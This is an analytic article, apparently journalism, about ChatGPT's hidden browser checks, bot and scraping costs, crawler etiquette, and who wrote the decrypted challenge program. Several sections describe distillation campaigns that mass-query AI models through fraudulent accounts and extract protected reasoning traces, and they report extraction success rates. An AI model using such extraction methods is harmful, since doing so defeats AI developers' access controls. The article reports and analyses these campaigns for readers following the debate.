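In the first comment, he said the checks protect OpenAI's own products from bots, scraping, fraud and other misuse. He said a big reason for them was to keep ChatGPT open to people who don't pay or don't log in. His team wanted the limited supply of GPUs, the chips that run ChatGPT, to serve real users. He also said that OpenAI monitors delays and false positives, and that the effect on most people is negligible.

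In reply to a reader's question, he confirmed that OpenAI also ran the checks on logged-in users, for basically the same reason. He wrote that being logged in was a useful signal but didn't fully prevent automation, account abuse or other malicious traffic.

Commenters questioned the account because it was brand new. One pointed out that it had posted only two comments, both in this discussion, and asked how anyone could be sure it wasn't a bot OpenAI had deployed to defend itself. The poster gave no proof of their job. Still, a new account is weak evidence of deception, since an employee who had never used the forum would need one to reply.

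A bigger problem is that the comments include no figures for how many bots the checks stop or how much computing they save, so outsiders can only judge whether the reasoning makes sense.

### What a free answer costs

A commenter called nikitaga defended OpenAI against many others who accused it of a double standard because it scrapes websites itself. Sending someone an ordinary web page costs a site almost nothing, nikitaga pointed out, but a chatbot has to compute a new answer to each question, which costs far more.

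OpenAI also lets customers' software send questions through its application programming interface (API), and charges for the computing used. A program that operates the free website gets similar answers without paying. Within about an hour of the post appearing on Hacker News, a user called simonw suggested that OpenAI wanted to stop people from using logged-out ChatGPT as a free API.

Suppose that an answer costs OpenAI 0.2 cents in computing. One person asks ten questions a day, while a script asks one every five seconds around the clock. All the numbers here are made up:

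| | Person | Script |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per day | 10 | 17,280 |
| Computing cost per day | 2 cents | $34.56 |
| Computing cost per 30 days | 60 cents | $1,036.80 |

The script costs OpenAI as much to serve as 1,728 people. If the API charged half a cent per answer, the script's operator would save about $2,600 a month by using the website instead, which is a good reason to spend time getting past a simple defence.

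Bots can also reduce the number of free answers other users get. Suppose OpenAI sets aside enough GPUs for ten million free answers a day, and a million people share them equally, so each person gets ten. About 116 scripts like the one in the table would use two million of those answers, leaving eight per person. OpenAI could spend money on more GPUs, or it could lower the free limit or stop offering free access, which would leave users with less.

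Another commenter thought OpenAI was less worried about scraping than about people using free GPUs to produce abusive material anonymously. If a spammer generates thousands of messages without logging in, OpenAI has no account to ban. This concern would fit the staff statement's mention of "fraud", though the statement gives no examples.

Some users value access without an account. One said it was a big part of why they preferred ChatGPT to competitors such as Google's Gemini. Another used ChatGPT in a private browser window to get answers unaffected by earlier conversations.

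A user called gruez recalled that ChatGPT originally required people to sign up and verify a phone number. They disliked browser fingerprinting but preferred it to a compulsory login. This may be the best privacy argument for the checks. A phone number usually identifies a person more directly than a graphics card does, and a login lets OpenAI link that person's conversations to each other. The argument is much weaker for people who log in anyway, because they give OpenAI their account details and still have to pass the checks.

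### What OpenAI's terms prohibit

The rules for individual users outside Europe are in OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect on 1 January, almost three months before Buchodi's post. Users may not:

- extract data or ChatGPT's answers automatically or with a program
- get around rate limits, which cap how much someone can use a service in a given time, or bypass other protective measures
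- use the answers to develop models that compete with OpenAI's
- share their login details or let anyone else use their account.

The terms don't mention CAPTCHAs, but "protective measures" is broad enough to include them and the silent checks that Buchodi described. OpenAI also treats such tests as a normal part of using ChatGPT, advising company networks not to block Cloudflare's challenge domain.

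The ban on automated extraction has no minimum amount, so a student whose script collects five answers for a class project could break the same rule as a company that collects five million. OpenAI does offer programs a permitted route through its APIs. Its *Business Terms*, which cover companies and developers, prohibit extracting data by any method "other than as permitted through the APIs".

OpenAI's terms for individual users also prohibit reverse engineering, and Buchodi's analysis could fall under this ban. However, the ban doesn't apply where the law protects such work. It also mentions OpenAI's source code, models, algorithms and systems, so it may not cover a Cloudflare program.

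### Copying a model through its answers

The ban on developing competing models suggests that the checks may also be meant to prevent unauthorized distillation. In distillation, a developer trains one AI model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. AI companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but a competitor can do it without permission by asking a model a huge number of questions and saving the answers.

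OpenAI was worried about people evading its restrictions before Buchodi's post. In February 2026 it sent a memo about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters quoted OpenAI's claim that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees were developing ways around its access restrictions. Bloomberg also reported, in the Taipei Times (2026), that OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences.

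Other companies published numbers. Google found more than 100,000 prompts in one attempt to extract Gemini's full reasoning, apparently to reproduce the model's abilities in languages other than English. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One of them, MiniMax, accounted for more than 13 million of those exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

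The reported numbers grew during the year. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June. By September, Anthropic had attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (ClawBeat, 2026).

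In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, OpenAI described a campaign to obtain its models' protected reasoning, the internal record of how a model works through a task. OpenAI first saw the activity in early July. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI blamed people associated with the Chinese company Moonshot AI for part of the campaign without offering hard evidence.

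In November, OpenAI published a longer report on its defences. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, OpenAI was banning thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of linked accounts a week. OpenAI wanted to make distillation slower and more expensive and to leave the copiers with less material. Bot checks could help with this, because they can raise the cost of each answer even when they don't stop every bot.

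The link between distillation and these particular checks seems to rest on guesses by Hacker News commenters, one of whom wrote that the staff statement sounded like "anti-distillation". The statement mentions scraping, which could include distillation, but not competitors or model training.

The known campaigns also relied heavily on other routes. Anthropic described traffic through its API and through cloud companies that offer Claude, and didn't mention browser checks among its defences. A test that runs on ChatGPT's website can't check requests sent through the API.

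Some of OpenAI's defences work in the model and the API instead. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports an internal OpenAI test in which attackers trying to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. In another OpenAI experiment, models trained on the exact reasoning did better than models trained on summaries of it. A bot that only copies what ChatGPT's website displays would therefore miss some of the most useful training material.

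Preventing distillation is still a plausible secondary motive, since ordinary answers are also useful for training other models. But the cost of free computing explains more of what is public about the checks, and it is the reason given in the staff statement.

### Why OpenAI also checks logged-in users

Checks may still be needed after someone logs in, even though OpenAI can limit or ban their account. A Hacker News user argued that accounts are free, so they can also serve as a free API with a little more effort. If someone can create 500 accounts with a script, requiring a login only adds a step.

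Anthropic has had this problem on a large scale. It found that resellers of access to Claude ran networks of fraudulent accounts and replaced each banned account with a new one. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to spot.

Paying doesn't prove that a person is using the account either. The campaigns in ClawBeat's summary used stolen credit cards as well as fraudulent accounts. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. The advisory lists several GPT models among those copied.

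Bots can also use real people's accounts. Suppose a thief gets someone's ChatGPT password from a leak at another website and gives it to a script. The name, password and payment history are genuine, so unusual browser readings or typing may be the only signs that the owner isn't the one using the account.

This also helps explain why ChatGPT would run a check with every message. If it tested the browser only at login, a bot operator could log in by hand and then let a script take over. A new token for each message forces the script to keep passing the test.

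One commenter pointed out that paid services commonly restrict what customers may do. Another replied that people who stay within the limits they have paid for are not abusing the service, and that abuse checks should apply only to free access. This second commenter compared ChatGPT to internet providers that sell "unlimited" plans and then complain about heavy users.

Both have a point, because the price of a subscription depends on how much the average customer uses. Suppose a $20 plan allows 3,000 answers a month, the average subscriber asks for 300, and each answer costs OpenAI 2 cents. The average subscriber then costs $6, while a script that uses the full allowance costs $60. OpenAI could lower the allowance to 1,000 answers and drop the checks, but then people with an unusually busy month would run out. The checks let it keep a generous limit for people without letting bots use all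 of it. This is a pricing choice, though, and a subscriber might reasonably prefer a lower limit to having a program inspect their browser.

OpenAI seems to take a similar approach on phones. A Hacker News user noticed that ChatGPT's Android app uses Play Integrity, a Google service that helps developers check whether an app and the device running it are genuine. The same user said that Claude's app doesn't use it but does require a login. If so, Anthropic has decided it can do without this test when every user has an account. Its trouble with fraudulent accounts suggests that a login alone is not enough, although much of the traffic from those accounts never went through an app.

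### Whether rate limits would be enough

A simpler defence would be to cap how many questions each user can ask. A commenter in the thread under MyNameIsNickT's statement argued that a site should never trust the user's computer, and should instead limit each IP address or account so that nobody can use the service at machine speed. A server can enforce such a limit without examining anyone's graphics card. ChatGPT already limits free use, and one free user said they got only about three questions before the model's quality dropped. Switching heavy users to a cheaper model also reduces how much a bot can cost OpenAI.

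Without a login, it is hard to tell which requests come from the same user. The server could use a cookie, a small piece of data that a site stores in the browser, but a script can delete its cookies after each question. An IP address is harder to change, but a website owner in the thread described thousands of requests, each from a different address, which made limits per address useless.

Suppose ChatGPT allowed 20 free questions a day from each IP address. A bot operator with 5,000 addresses could get 100,000 answers a day, while 300 people whose internet provider gave them the same address would have to share 20 questions. Lowering the limit to ten would still allow the operator 50,000 answers a day and would leave most of the 300 people with none.

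Limits per account avoid the problem of shared addresses, but large campaigns can spread their questions across many accounts. The 29 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June averaged 1,160 per account, or about 13 a day if spread over three full months, which an ordinary person could easily reach. Some campaigns were more concentrated. Anthropic said Moonshot AI used hundreds of accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges, an average of at least 3,400 per account, so a strict limit would have hindered it more.

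The total a bot operator can collect is roughly the number of accounts or addresses multiplied by the limit on each. Rate limits reduce how much each account or address can collect, while bot checks can make it more expensive to add more of them. An operator who has to run a real browser for each of 25,000 accounts, instead of a lightweight script, pays more for computing even if every browser passes.

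To find linked accounts, Anthropic looks for shared payment methods, coordinated timing and near-identical prompts across many accounts, and the US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. These methods run on the company's own servers and need no readings from the browser, so they are a stronger alternative to the checks than rate limits alone. However, patterns take time and several requests to appear, and the methods work poorly for logged-out visitors, who have no payment method or account history. A browser check can reject a bot's first question before OpenAI uses any GPU time to answer it.

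## The critics' case against the checks

Most of the replies to MyNameIsNickT, the OpenAI employee, were critical. Some were only insults, which have no bearing on the merits of the checks. One user told him to show integrity by quitting, and another wrote that history would not be kind to him. Someone else objected that it was wrong to blame an engineer for the decisions of the company's leaders. The number of critics is not a measure of public opinion, because annoyed people are more likely to comment and Hacker News probably has a much larger share of website owners and users of privacy tools than the general public.

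### The charge of a double standard

The staff statement listed scraping as a form of abuse. Readers quickly pointed out that OpenAI had scraped other people's websites to train its models, and one wrote that ChatGPT wouldn't exist otherwise. OpenAI's documentation describes GPTBot, a crawler that moves from page to page and saves content that may be used for training.

nikitaga had defended OpenAI on grounds of cost. A user called Aurornis offered another defence, taking "scraping" in the statement to mean people automating a browser to use ChatGPT as a free API. On this reading, OpenAI was complaining about people taking its computing power, not about copying in general. OpenAI's terms go further, though, and prohibit automated extraction even in tiny amounts.

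Critics replied that nikitaga had counted only the cost of delivering a page. A news article might cost a fraction of a cent to send but thousands of dollars to research and write. A chatbot that answers from the article can also draw readers away from it. Wikipedia's human page views were 8% lower from March to August 2025 than in the same months of 2024, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. Wikipedia attributed the drop to social media as well as AI search.

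Several commenters called the training data stolen, but US courts haven't settled whether OpenAI needed permission. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, describes a group of lawsuits, including cases from the Authors Guild and *The New York Times*. The publishers say OpenAI copied their work without a licence to make competing products. OpenAI says its models learn from the works without reproducing them, which would make the training fair use, a US rule that allows some copying without permission. The question was still before a federal judge in New York in November 2026.

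The double-standard argument doesn't depend on the outcome. One commenter sarcastically told MyNameIsNickT that the checks were perfectly understandable, because the commenter used Anubis to protect services from OpenAI for exactly the same reasons. The comparison counts against OpenAI, but it also supports the checks, because if a volunteer project may test visitors' browsers to protect its server, it is hard to explain why OpenAI may not. The double standard is therefore a better argument for changing how OpenAI treats other sites than for removing the checks from ChatGPT.

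### What crawlers cost other sites

Website owners also disputed that pages cost almost nothing to deliver, even static ones, which are the same for every visitor. They gave examples:

- One had paid about $3 a month for years, then received a bill for more than $800. The site hadn't changed since 2016.
- Another ran a site for users of Plan 9, an obscure operating system, and served about a terabyte a month in pages of 10 to 30 kilobytes. That is between 33 million and 100 million page loads.
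- A third found that merely setting up encrypted connections took more than half of the server's processing power.

One owner of a mostly static site didn't mind the scraping, which led to good chatbot answers on the site's niche topic. Others noted that some companies host static pages for free. The owner with the $800 bill moved the site to Cloudflare's storage service and now pays nothing. Static hosting is harder for a forum or a code archive, where the server may have to search a database to build each page.

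nikitaga asked whether there was any evidence beyond anecdotes. The best comes from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, reported that the bandwidth used to download images, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of scrapers collecting images for AI models. Bots made up about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the traffic that was most expensive to serve.

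The difference comes from caching, the practice of keeping copies of popular pages in data centres near readers. If a thousand people in Brazil read about the same football match, most get a nearby copy. A crawler also requests articles that nobody has opened in months, and those requests have to travel to one of the main data centres. If the two percentages cover the same kinds of request, a bot's page view produces about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's.

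The extra load leaves less room for sudden demand from people. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate on Wikimedia's site. Some of its internet connections filled up for about an hour, so pages loaded slowly for some readers.

A Wikipedia editor replied that Wikimedia was partly to blame, because it hadn't offered a bulk download of its images for over a decade. Mueller answered that bots also scraped material available in bulk. She suggested that companies that collect data from the whole web prefer one tool that works everywhere.

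An experiment cited in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) supports the caching explanation. Researchers sent simulated AI traffic to a common type of cache. When a quarter of the requests came from AI, the cache lacked the requested page twice as often as before.

AI traffic has also grown since Wikimedia's report. Benjamin (2026), in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*, reported figures from the data company 51Degrees showing that visits by AI bots rose more than 60% in a year. According to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, the security company HUMAN found that crawlers collecting training data produced 68% of the AI traffic it observed in 2025, whereas one Hacker News user bet that 95% of the traffic came from chatbots looking things up for users.

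These figures don't show how much of the load comes from OpenAI. Heise online's *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia* pointed out that Wikimedia didn't name the bots' operators. One commenter thought the worst offenders were little-known companies hoping to sell data to the big AI developers, and that OpenAI mostly behaved well. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on data from DataDome, which sells bot protection. *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* put GPTBot's share of AI crawling at 11.7% in July 2025, up from 4.7% a year earlier. Such counts can miss bots that hide who runs them.

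OpenAI's crawlers have caused damage. In January 2025 they visited the online shop of Triplegangers, which sells 3D models, so often that it went down, according to *AI crawlers are making even the most generous websites miserable*. In the Hacker News thread, a wiki's owner said OpenAI's crawler had got stuck in a loop and slowed the wiki down.

### Whether sites can refuse OpenAI's crawlers

A commenter defended the large AI companies by linking to their opt-outs, which use robots.txt, a file on a website that lists the pages crawlers should avoid. OpenAI lets sites refuse GPTBot, which collects training data, separately from OAI-SearchBot, which finds pages for ChatGPT's search results. A shop could therefore keep its product descriptions out of training and still appear in ChatGPT's answers.

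Many large sites use the first option. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 25.2% of the thousand most visited websites blocked GPTBot entirely, compared with 10.6% of the top million. Owners of the other sites may not object to GPTBot, or may never have heard of it.

Critics in the thread had several objections to opt-outs:

- OpenAI takes the content unless the owner objects, when it should ask first.
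- A site owner has to find and refuse every AI company's crawler.
- An opt-out comes too late for pages that OpenAI has already used in training.
- OpenAI might get the same pages from another company or from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

A proposal from October 2026 addresses the second objection. It would let a site use one robots.txt entry to refuse AI training by every participating company. OpenAI promised in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* to honour the entry "in the coming months". But one critic reads the draft as still allowing training by default. Another critic, quoted in Abu-Fadel's *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (2026), complains that the companies haven't promised to avoid Common Crawl or data bought from other scrapers.

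robots.txt also can't stop a crawler that ignores it. As *terms.txt* (2026) explains, the file states a preference and can't verify that a visitor calling itself GPTBot really is GPTBot. OpenAI publishes its crawlers' IP addresses, so a site's server can check this itself.

Abu-Fadel also reports that only 0.15% of about a billion requests by the crawlers of OpenAI and three other companies were for robots.txt. This figure doesn't show whether the crawlers obeyed the file, because a crawler can read it once and then fetch thousands of pages. If the requests went to 50 sites over 30 days, 0.15% would be about 1,000 requests for the file per site per day.

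The double standard is clearest in OpenAI's rules for a third visitor, ChatGPT-User, which opens web pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question. OpenAI warns that robots.txt "may not apply" to it, because a person started the visit. But a person also starts a script that sends questions to ChatGPT, and OpenAI doesn't accept that as an excuse. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* cites an audit of ChatGPT and Claude in which even one question could trigger 10 to 40 page requests.

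OpenAI has a fair defence on cost, since it could answer that 40 pages cost less to serve than one chatbot answer and that sites can still block ChatGPT-User by its published addresses. But that defence doesn't explain why a site's written refusal should count for less than OpenAI's.

### Why check someone who pays?

Several people asked MyNameIsNickT whether paying subscribers could be exempt. He didn't answer or say whether the checks were equally strict for everyone.

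Subscribers have a stronger case against the checks than other logged-in users do. OpenAI has their payment details and a record of their past use, sets their usage limits, and can suspend their accounts. A subscriber who uses a script to ask 20 questions within those limits costs OpenAI no more than one who types the same questions. OpenAI can tell free users that the checks are a condition of free access, but that argument doesn't apply to subscribers.

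Bot operators can easily replace free accounts, but 25,000 paid accounts at $20 a month each would cost them $500,000 a month. The fee is a weaker barrier to people who use stolen credit cards or share subscriptions.

Stolen accounts are another reason to check subscribers. One subscriber, whose account was linked to a very old email address, asked why OpenAI didn't contact the owner if it thought someone had taken over an account. OpenAI could do that, but it would first need a reason to suspect a takeover, and an unfamiliar browser is an obvious one.

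OpenAI could limit full checks to riskier situations. For instance, it might run them on a subscriber who logs in from a new device or suddenly asks hundreds of questions an hour, but not on one who has used the same laptop for two years. A thief with a stolen password would still face the checks, because he would normally be on a new device.

This compromise requires the server to recognise the old laptop. A cookie would usually be enough, but malicious software can copy cookies to another computer. If OpenAI used a browser fingerprint instead, it would collect much the same readings that the subscriber wanted to avoid. A cookie-based exemption would let some bots through, but most subscribers would avoid being checked with every message. No public information shows whether OpenAI has tried one.

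### An inspection that users can't see

Another commenter asked why the server scrambled the program at all, arguing that skilled attackers would decrypt it anyway, as Buchodi had, and that the secrecy made it look as though OpenAI had something to be ashamed of. Someone replied that the purpose was to make the program as hard as possible to study, and joked that OpenAI could use an "I am a human" checkbox if it wanted an easy test.

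The reply is right that a detailed list would help bot operators. If they knew the program looked for three particular names in the page's data, they could add those names to an imitation browser and ignore everything else. Without the list, they have to work out what the program reads or copy a real browser more completely, and both take time.

However, secrecy also affects ordinary users, few of whom could decrypt the program. Any website can change its scripts without notice, but scrambling makes a change harder for outsiders to spot. If a later version read a new kind of data, users would not know unless someone repeated Buchodi's work.

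OpenAI's silence also leads people to guess. One commenter suspected that ChatGPT might be collecting every keystroke as people typed. Another checked the page's network traffic and found that each key press only produced a list of suggested completions. OpenAI could have settled the matter for people who don't know how to check with a sentence about what it does with unsent text.

MyNameIsNickT explained the purpose of the checks but didn't name any of the readings. OpenAI could say much more without giving bot operators a useful list:

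| Subject | What OpenAI could tell users | What would help bot operators |
|---|---|---|
| Browser and page | The general kinds of data it reads, such as graphics and fonts | The exact names and the combinations that look false |
| Typing | That it measures timing, and whether it keeps the text | How regular the timing must be to seem suspicious |
| Storage | How long it keeps the readings and whether it links them to an account | Nothing obvious |
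| Failed checks | That a check failed, and how to appeal | Which reading caused the failure |
| Accuracy | How often it mistakes people for bots | Which bots it fails to detect |

The row on failed checks involves the hardest choice. A person who failed because of a privacy setting would want to know which setting to change, but a bot operator could use the same message to fix one reading at a time until the bot passed. A general notice with a way to appeal would help the person without giving the operator such precise feedback.

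Cloudflare already makes this kind of disclosure. It publishes the general types of test that Turnstile runs and examples of the data it uses, but keeps the details of its detection private. OpenAI probably has some of the accuracy figures, since MyNameIsNickT said the company monitors false positives. A bot operator couldn't work out what to change from one overall error rate published each year.

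## How sound the analysis is and whose program it describes

Critics and defenders of the checks mostly accepted Buchodi's technical account. But it comes from a single pseudonymous blogger, and some of its details are wrong or inconsistent. The claim that the main program belongs to Cloudflare is also doubtful, which matters because Cloudflare's privacy promises cover only its own software.

### What 377 programs can show

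Buchodi collected the 377 challenge programs from the traffic of 32 users who had agreed to take part, and decrypted every one. A separate check of 50 requests supports the claim that the keys are sent with the scrambled data.

The decryption is probably the most reliable part of the work, because a wrong key produces nonsense. Suppose each instruction starts with one of 256 possible numbers, of which the interpreter recognises 28. If a wrong key produced random numbers, the chance of ten valid instructions in a row would be about one in four billion, and even the shortest program had 417 instructions. Buchodi might have misunderstood what some instructions do, but could hardly have found hundreds of working programs by accident.

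A sample with no exceptions doesn't prove that exceptions don't exist. Suppose that 1% of all programs used a different kind of scrambling, which Buchodi's method couldn't handle. The chance that 377 randomly chosen programs would include none of them is 0.99 to the power of 377, or about 2%. If the rate were 0.8%, the chance would be about 5%, which is where statisticians usually draw the line. A quick way to find this limit is to divide 3 by the size of the sample:

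| Sample | Size | Highest plausible rate of exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 377 | 0.8% |
| Requests in the key check | 50 | 6% |
| Users | 32 | 9% |

The 0.8% figure assumes that the programs are independent, but each user supplied about 12 of them on average. OpenAI also doesn't treat all users alike. performance.dev found 192 groups of experiments in the data that ChatGPT's server sent to a visitor, and the server chose the settings according to the visitor's ID and region. Some of the settings changed how the page loads its code.

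If OpenAI were testing a different challenge program on 5% of its users, there would be a 19% chance that none of Buchodi's 32 participants was among them. All 377 programs in the sample would then be the ordinary version. For claims about ChatGPT's users in general, 9% is therefore the safer limit.

Even the 9% limit holds only if Buchodi chose the participants at random. People who let a security researcher record their traffic probably aren't typical, and they may have lived in the same country or used similar computers. The sample also doesn't cover any changes OpenAI has made since March.

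A single program that looked for React data would be enough to show that ChatGPT had made such a check, so the sample size hardly matters for the post's most striking finding. It matters more for the broader claim that everyone gets a program like this with every message.

### Mistakes in the post

Buchodi reported 55 properties, but the categories in the post add up to only 46. Either the list leaves out nine properties or the total is wrong. This doesn't affect the finding about application state, since the list includes the three names from ChatGPT's app. But if the total is right, the list omits 16% of what the program reads, and readers can't tell whether the missing properties are harmless.

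Another mistake concerns the location values. Buchodi wrote that they would be missing or inconsistent if a bot contacted OpenAI's server directly or used a proxy (a computer that passes on someone else's requests) outside Cloudflare's network. In the Hacker News thread where Nick of OpenAI defended the checks, one user doubted that OpenAI would leave its server open to direct connections.

A proxy wouldn't avoid Cloudflare either. The request would go from the bot to the proxy, then to Cloudflare, and then to OpenAI. Cloudflare would add the proxy's location, so the location data wouldn't be missing.

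Several users in the thread thought an AI had written the post, and some dismissed it as "AI slop". One complained that it had 11 headings for about 1,000 words. Another said it read like an exposé but revealed only that OpenAI wanted people to use its real app. Defenders asked the critics to name a factual mistake, and one said the post was worth reading even if AI had written it.

No one proved that AI helped write the post, and the decryption doesn't depend on who wrote it. But the post does contain mistakes about proxies and headless browsers, as well as the unexplained count, which answers the defenders' question. A language model or a careless person can easily introduce such errors when turning technical notes into an article. The errors are a reason to trust the data Buchodi extracted from the programs more than the post's explanations of it.

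### What others have confirmed

No one else appears to have recorded and decrypted the programs and published the results. Penligent reviewed the post's claims but didn't repeat the work. The company gave a low rating to the claim that the evidence proves Cloudflare reads people's prompts, because it found no support for this in official sources or in Buchodi's write-up.

performance.dev's findings in July confirmed parts of the account, such as the app data in the page and Sentinel's background requests, but didn't involve decrypting anything. The article also repeated the claim that Cloudflare's challenge inspects React data, relying on the earlier research for this.

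performance.dev observed that Sentinel started in a sandboxed iframe, a page within a page that the browser can isolate from its surroundings, and thought this kept the checks separate from the app. That is hard to reconcile with Buchodi's observation that the program reads the router context in the main page, which a completely isolated program couldn't do. OpenAI may have isolated the iframe only partly, run the program outside it, or changed the arrangement after March. A replication could show which.

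It seems that neither OpenAI nor Cloudflare has published a technical response, and that Cloudflare hasn't commented. MyNameIsNickT referred to "these checks" and explained why OpenAI invests in them, but he didn't confirm or correct any detail of the post. His silence on the details is little evidence of whether the post is accurate, since a company has good reason not to discuss how its bot detection works.

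### The case for Cloudflare

Many readers accepted Buchodi's attribution without question. When a Hacker News user asked OpenAI to share its methods, someone else replied, "It's just Cloudflare." The attribution is reasonable because the token's name includes "Turnstile", the program reads location values that originally come from Cloudflare, and ChatGPT certainly uses Cloudflare's tests.

ChatGPT's use of those tests became obvious on 18 November 2025, when Cloudflare had a worldwide outage. Bloomberg Government's *Widespread Cloudflare Outage Blocks NJ Transit, ChatGPT Websites* (2025) listed ChatGPT among the unreachable sites. According to Windows Central's *ChatGPT was completely down*, visitors saw a request to unblock Cloudflare's challenge domain. In an undated post on OpenAI's forum, *Windows Client Issuing Cloudflare Challenge*, a user complained that ChatGPT's Windows app showed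 a Cloudflare test every time it started and never completed the test.

These were visible tests at the start of a visit, though, and ChatGPT could use them alongside a hidden program of OpenAI's own.

The name "Turnstile" is weaker evidence than it seems. A turnstile is an ordinary kind of gate, so a programmer at OpenAI might have chosen the word independently. It's also possible that ChatGPT once sent a real Turnstile token under this name and OpenAI kept the name when it replaced the test.

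The location values come from Cloudflare, but that doesn't show that the program does too. Cloudflare adds them to requests after they leave the browser, so the program probably reads copies that ChatGPT's server wrote into the page. Two other sources support this inference.

In *The Curious Case of ChatGPT-share*, the reporter Hakan (2025) described examining more than 8,000 shared ChatGPT conversations saved by the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. The HTML contained a field called "cfConnectingIp" next to one called "userCountry", and Hakan at first wondered whether ChatGPT was exposing the IP addresses of people who had shared their chats.

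To find out whose IP address appeared in the HTML, Hakan's colleague Christo Buschek shared a conversation and opened the link twice, once normally and once through a VPN. The address changed, so it belonged to whoever was viewing the page. In the archived copies, the addresses seemed to belong to the Wayback Machine. Cloudflare puts a visitor's address in a header called "cf-connecting-ip", and "cfConnectingIp" is that name in the usual JavaScript style. Hakan published this in December 2025, more than three months before Buchodi's post.

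The other source is an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, *ChatGPT keeps a Bot score on you!*. A paying user found a block labelled "cf_headers" in their ChatGPT logs. It contained their city, their country, a Cloudflare bot score of 89, and two fields whose names began with "oai", presumably for OpenAI. The user worried about the score until others explained that 1 means almost certainly a bot and 99 almost certainly a person.

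OpenAI's server therefore receives Cloudflare's values and stores at least some of them. These records mix Cloudflare's names with OpenAI's, which suggests that OpenAI's software put them together. Cloudflare could in principle insert the values itself, because it delivers ChatGPT's pages.

### The case for OpenAI

According to Buchodi, the program arrives in the reply to the "prepare" request, and OpenAI's Sentinel code runs it. performance.dev lists this request under Sentinel. Cloudflare's own challenge uses different addresses on ChatGPT's site, beginning with "cdn-cgi". The article attributes the React check to Cloudflare, but its own list of requests suggests that the program comes through OpenAI's system.

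The private instruction format also suggests that the programs are OpenAI's. Whoever generates them has to keep them compatible with the interpreter in the page. If Cloudflare generated the programs and OpenAI supplied the interpreter, the two companies would have to coordinate every change to the 28 kinds of instruction. That is possible, but it would be simpler for one company to maintain both.

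The arrangement also differs from the one that Cloudflare describes in its Turnstile documentation:

| | Turnstile in Cloudflare's documentation | The program in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Where the code comes from | Cloudflare's challenge domain | OpenAI's server and Sentinel files |
| What the token is called | cf-turnstile-response | OpenAI-Sentinel-Turnstile-Token |
| Who verifies the token | Cloudflare, at the request of the site's server | Unknown |
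| Whether it looks for one site's own data | Not mentioned | Yes, under three names from ChatGPT's app |

The token's name is weak evidence of whose program this is, because ChatGPT's code could rename an ordinary Turnstile token before sending it on. The program's search for ChatGPT's own data is stronger evidence. A user in the thread with Nick's statement pointed out that Turnstile works on sites that don't use React and, as far as they knew, has no settings for particular sites.

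One user replied that Cloudflare could tell from the data passing through its network whether a site uses React. But Cloudflare would need help from the site's developers, as another user noted, to know what a correctly loaded ChatGPT page contains.

OpenAI may have given such help. Some users guessed that it pays for a customised version of Turnstile, and one said that a customer with an eight-figure bill could ask for special treatment. Cloudflare's public feature list for its paid Turnstile plan includes unlimited widgets, temporary device IDs and the option to remove Cloudflare's branding, but no checks written for a particular site. A private agreement with a large customer might not appear there, though.

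Turnstile has a documented way to include a site's own data. According to Cloudflare, the site's code can attach custom data to a challenge, and Cloudflare returns it to the site's server with the result. A shop could use this to attach an order number. But here the site's code gives the data to Turnstile, whereas the program Buchodi described looks for the data itself.

In the staff statement, MyNameIsNickT said that his team monitors how much data the page has to load and tries to reduce the burden of the protections. This is weak evidence that OpenAI controls the program, since control would make that work easier, but a team can also reduce the burden of a supplier's test by running it less often.

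OpenAI probably wrote the program, or at least decided what it should look for in the page. A version of Turnstile that Cloudflare had adapted for OpenAI would leave many of the same traces, so the evidence isn't conclusive. The program is least likely to be the standard version of Turnstile, because Cloudflare would have no reason to include names from ChatGPT's code in that version.

Who wrote the program also matters to people who never use ChatGPT. One user in the thread concluded from the post that every site using Cloudflare gives the company access to the contents of its pages. If OpenAI wrote the program, Buchodi's findings are not evidence for that claim.

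### Whether the scrambling hides anything from OpenAI

Buchodi wrote that the scrambling keeps OpenAI from reading the program's raw results, but also that anyone with the full exchange can read them. These claims are hard to reconcile, because OpenAI's server sends the program and receives the token, so it has the same material that Buchodi decrypted.

The first claim makes more sense if Cloudflare wrote the program and OpenAI only forwards the tokens. With standard Turnstile, Cloudflare's reply includes whether the test succeeded, when it took place and on which site, but not readings such as screen width. OpenAI would have to decrypt the tokens to learn more, and it might never do so.

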